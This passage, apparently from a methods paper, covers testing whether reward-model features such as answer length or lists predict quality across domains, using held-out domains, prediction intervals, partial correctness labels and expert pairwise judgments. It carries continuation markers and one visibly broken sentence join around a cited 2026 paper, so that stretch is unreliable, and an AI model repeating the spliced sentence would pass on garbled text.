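An easy first test of transfer is to check whether verdicts on a feature carry over between different kinds of checkable task. The developer measures the feature's coefficient in several domains, such as proofs, programs, factual questions and summaries with checkable facts. The developer then leaves out one domain at a time and tries to predict the feature's coefficient there from its coefficients in the others.

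The length-only baseline in *Preference Proxy Evaluations* shows how results can fail to carry over between tasks. Its AUC was between 0.495 and 0.528 on four of the benchmarks. Someone who had only those results would expect about 0.51 on the programming questions, but the AUC there was 0.330. The results don't control for other features, and shown working or the amount of commenting might explain some of the difference. But if the relationship between length and quality can differ this much between mathematics and programming, a developer needs a good reason to expect it to be the same in mathematics and letters.

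With enough domains, the developer can also estimate how much a coefficient really varies, as the personnel psychologists did with validity. A 95% prediction interval for the coefficient in a new domain is

$$\hat\mu\pm t\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)^2},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the average coefficient, $\hat\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true coefficients between domains, and $t$ is a number slightly above 2 that depends on how many domains there are. Suppose eight domains give an average of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.095, and $\hat\tau$ is 0.25. The interval for the average runs from 0.08 to 0.52, so the feature predicts correct answers in general. But the interval for a ninth domain runs from −0.33 to 0.93, so it might well predict errors there.

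Even this interval assumes that the ninth domain is like a random draw from the same group as the other eight. Letters of condolence don't meet that assumption, because the properties that make a task checkable also make it different from them. Holding out domains can therefore show that a verdict is too fragile to carry over, but not that a robust verdict will hold on tasks without an answer key.

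### Checking parts of an open-ended answer

Many open-ended answers contain parts that a person or a program can check. For example, a travel itinerary gives opening hours, and a letter of condolence should have the right name and no invented memories. A developer can label these parts as right or wrong and test whether a feature predicts the labels, with the same controls as before.

Some researchers already reward such parts in training. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) — see

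 its style reward — has a language model write short programs that compare an answer with a reference answer on measurable properties such as length and markdown formatting. The language model also gives each program a weight, and the style reward is the weighted sum of the results. This makes style checkable in the sense that a program can compute it, but as labels for a test of length these programs would be circular, like the minimum word counts in IFEval. The labels have to concern something other than the feature, such as whether the opening hours are right.

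A label that covers only one part of an answer can also miss damage to the rest. Malik and colleagues added checkable instructions, such as answering without the letter u, to ordinary requests. They removed some instructions that were so strict that following them made the answers worse. They also took all four answers to a request from the same language model, to keep the general quality similar, and checked by hand that following the instruction had not spoiled the answer. A developer who tests lists in letters would need similar care, because letters with lists might get more names and dates right and still be bad letters.

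### Asking experts about a sample

People have to judge the remaining parts of quality. The developer can have experts compare pairs of ordinary answers to the same request, without telling them which features are under test, and use their verdicts in place of correctness labels. *LitBench* cites psychological research in which expert readers largely agreed when they ranked stories and poems, so such judgments need not be arbitrary. The sample can be fairly small if the effect is large. If experts prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, a developer needs about 190 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%. Controlling for other features, or using several pairs from the same request, raises that number.

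Experts may have their own taste for length, however, in which case the test would again measure a preference. To estimate this taste, the developer can show the same experts pairs of proofs, one correct and one incorrect, without the answer key. Suppose the longer proof is correct in 50% of these pairs but the experts choose it in 58%. They favour length by about 8 points more than correctness warrants. If they then choose the longer letter in 56% of pairs, their taste for length could explain that entire preference. This comparison assumes that the experts' taste is equally strong for proofs and letters, which may be wrong. Without the comparison, though, the developer could not tell whether a different result came from changing the task or changing the judge.

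### Agreement and reversed signs

If lists predict correct answers in most of the checkable domains, and experts also prefer advice with lists when the other features are equal, the developer has reason to think that lists are a sign of quality in the kind of advice the experts saw. Agreement among the checkable domains alone would be much weaker evidence, because a flaw shared by the checkers could produce it. For example, if every checker parsed numbered answers more reliably than unnumbered ones, lists would appear to help in every domain.

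If experts prefer letters without lists, the sign of the relationship between lists and quality has reversed. The result on checkable tasks could still be right, because lists may help in proofs and hurt in letters. But before changing the reward model, the developer should find out why the sign reversed. They can read the letters to check whether the program that detects lists has counted something else, such as the lines of an address. They can also ask the experts to rate accuracy and tone separately, to learn whether lists affect accuracy differently in letters or whether tone matters more there.

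If the sign reverses and the developer has ruled out a measurement error, no fixed number of points for lists can be right for both proofs and letters. The reward model would have to take the kind of request into account, and the developer would need to measure the model's sensitivity to lists separately for proofs and letters. If the expert result has a wide interval around zero, it shows neither agreement nor reversal, and the developer can draw a conclusion only about proofs.
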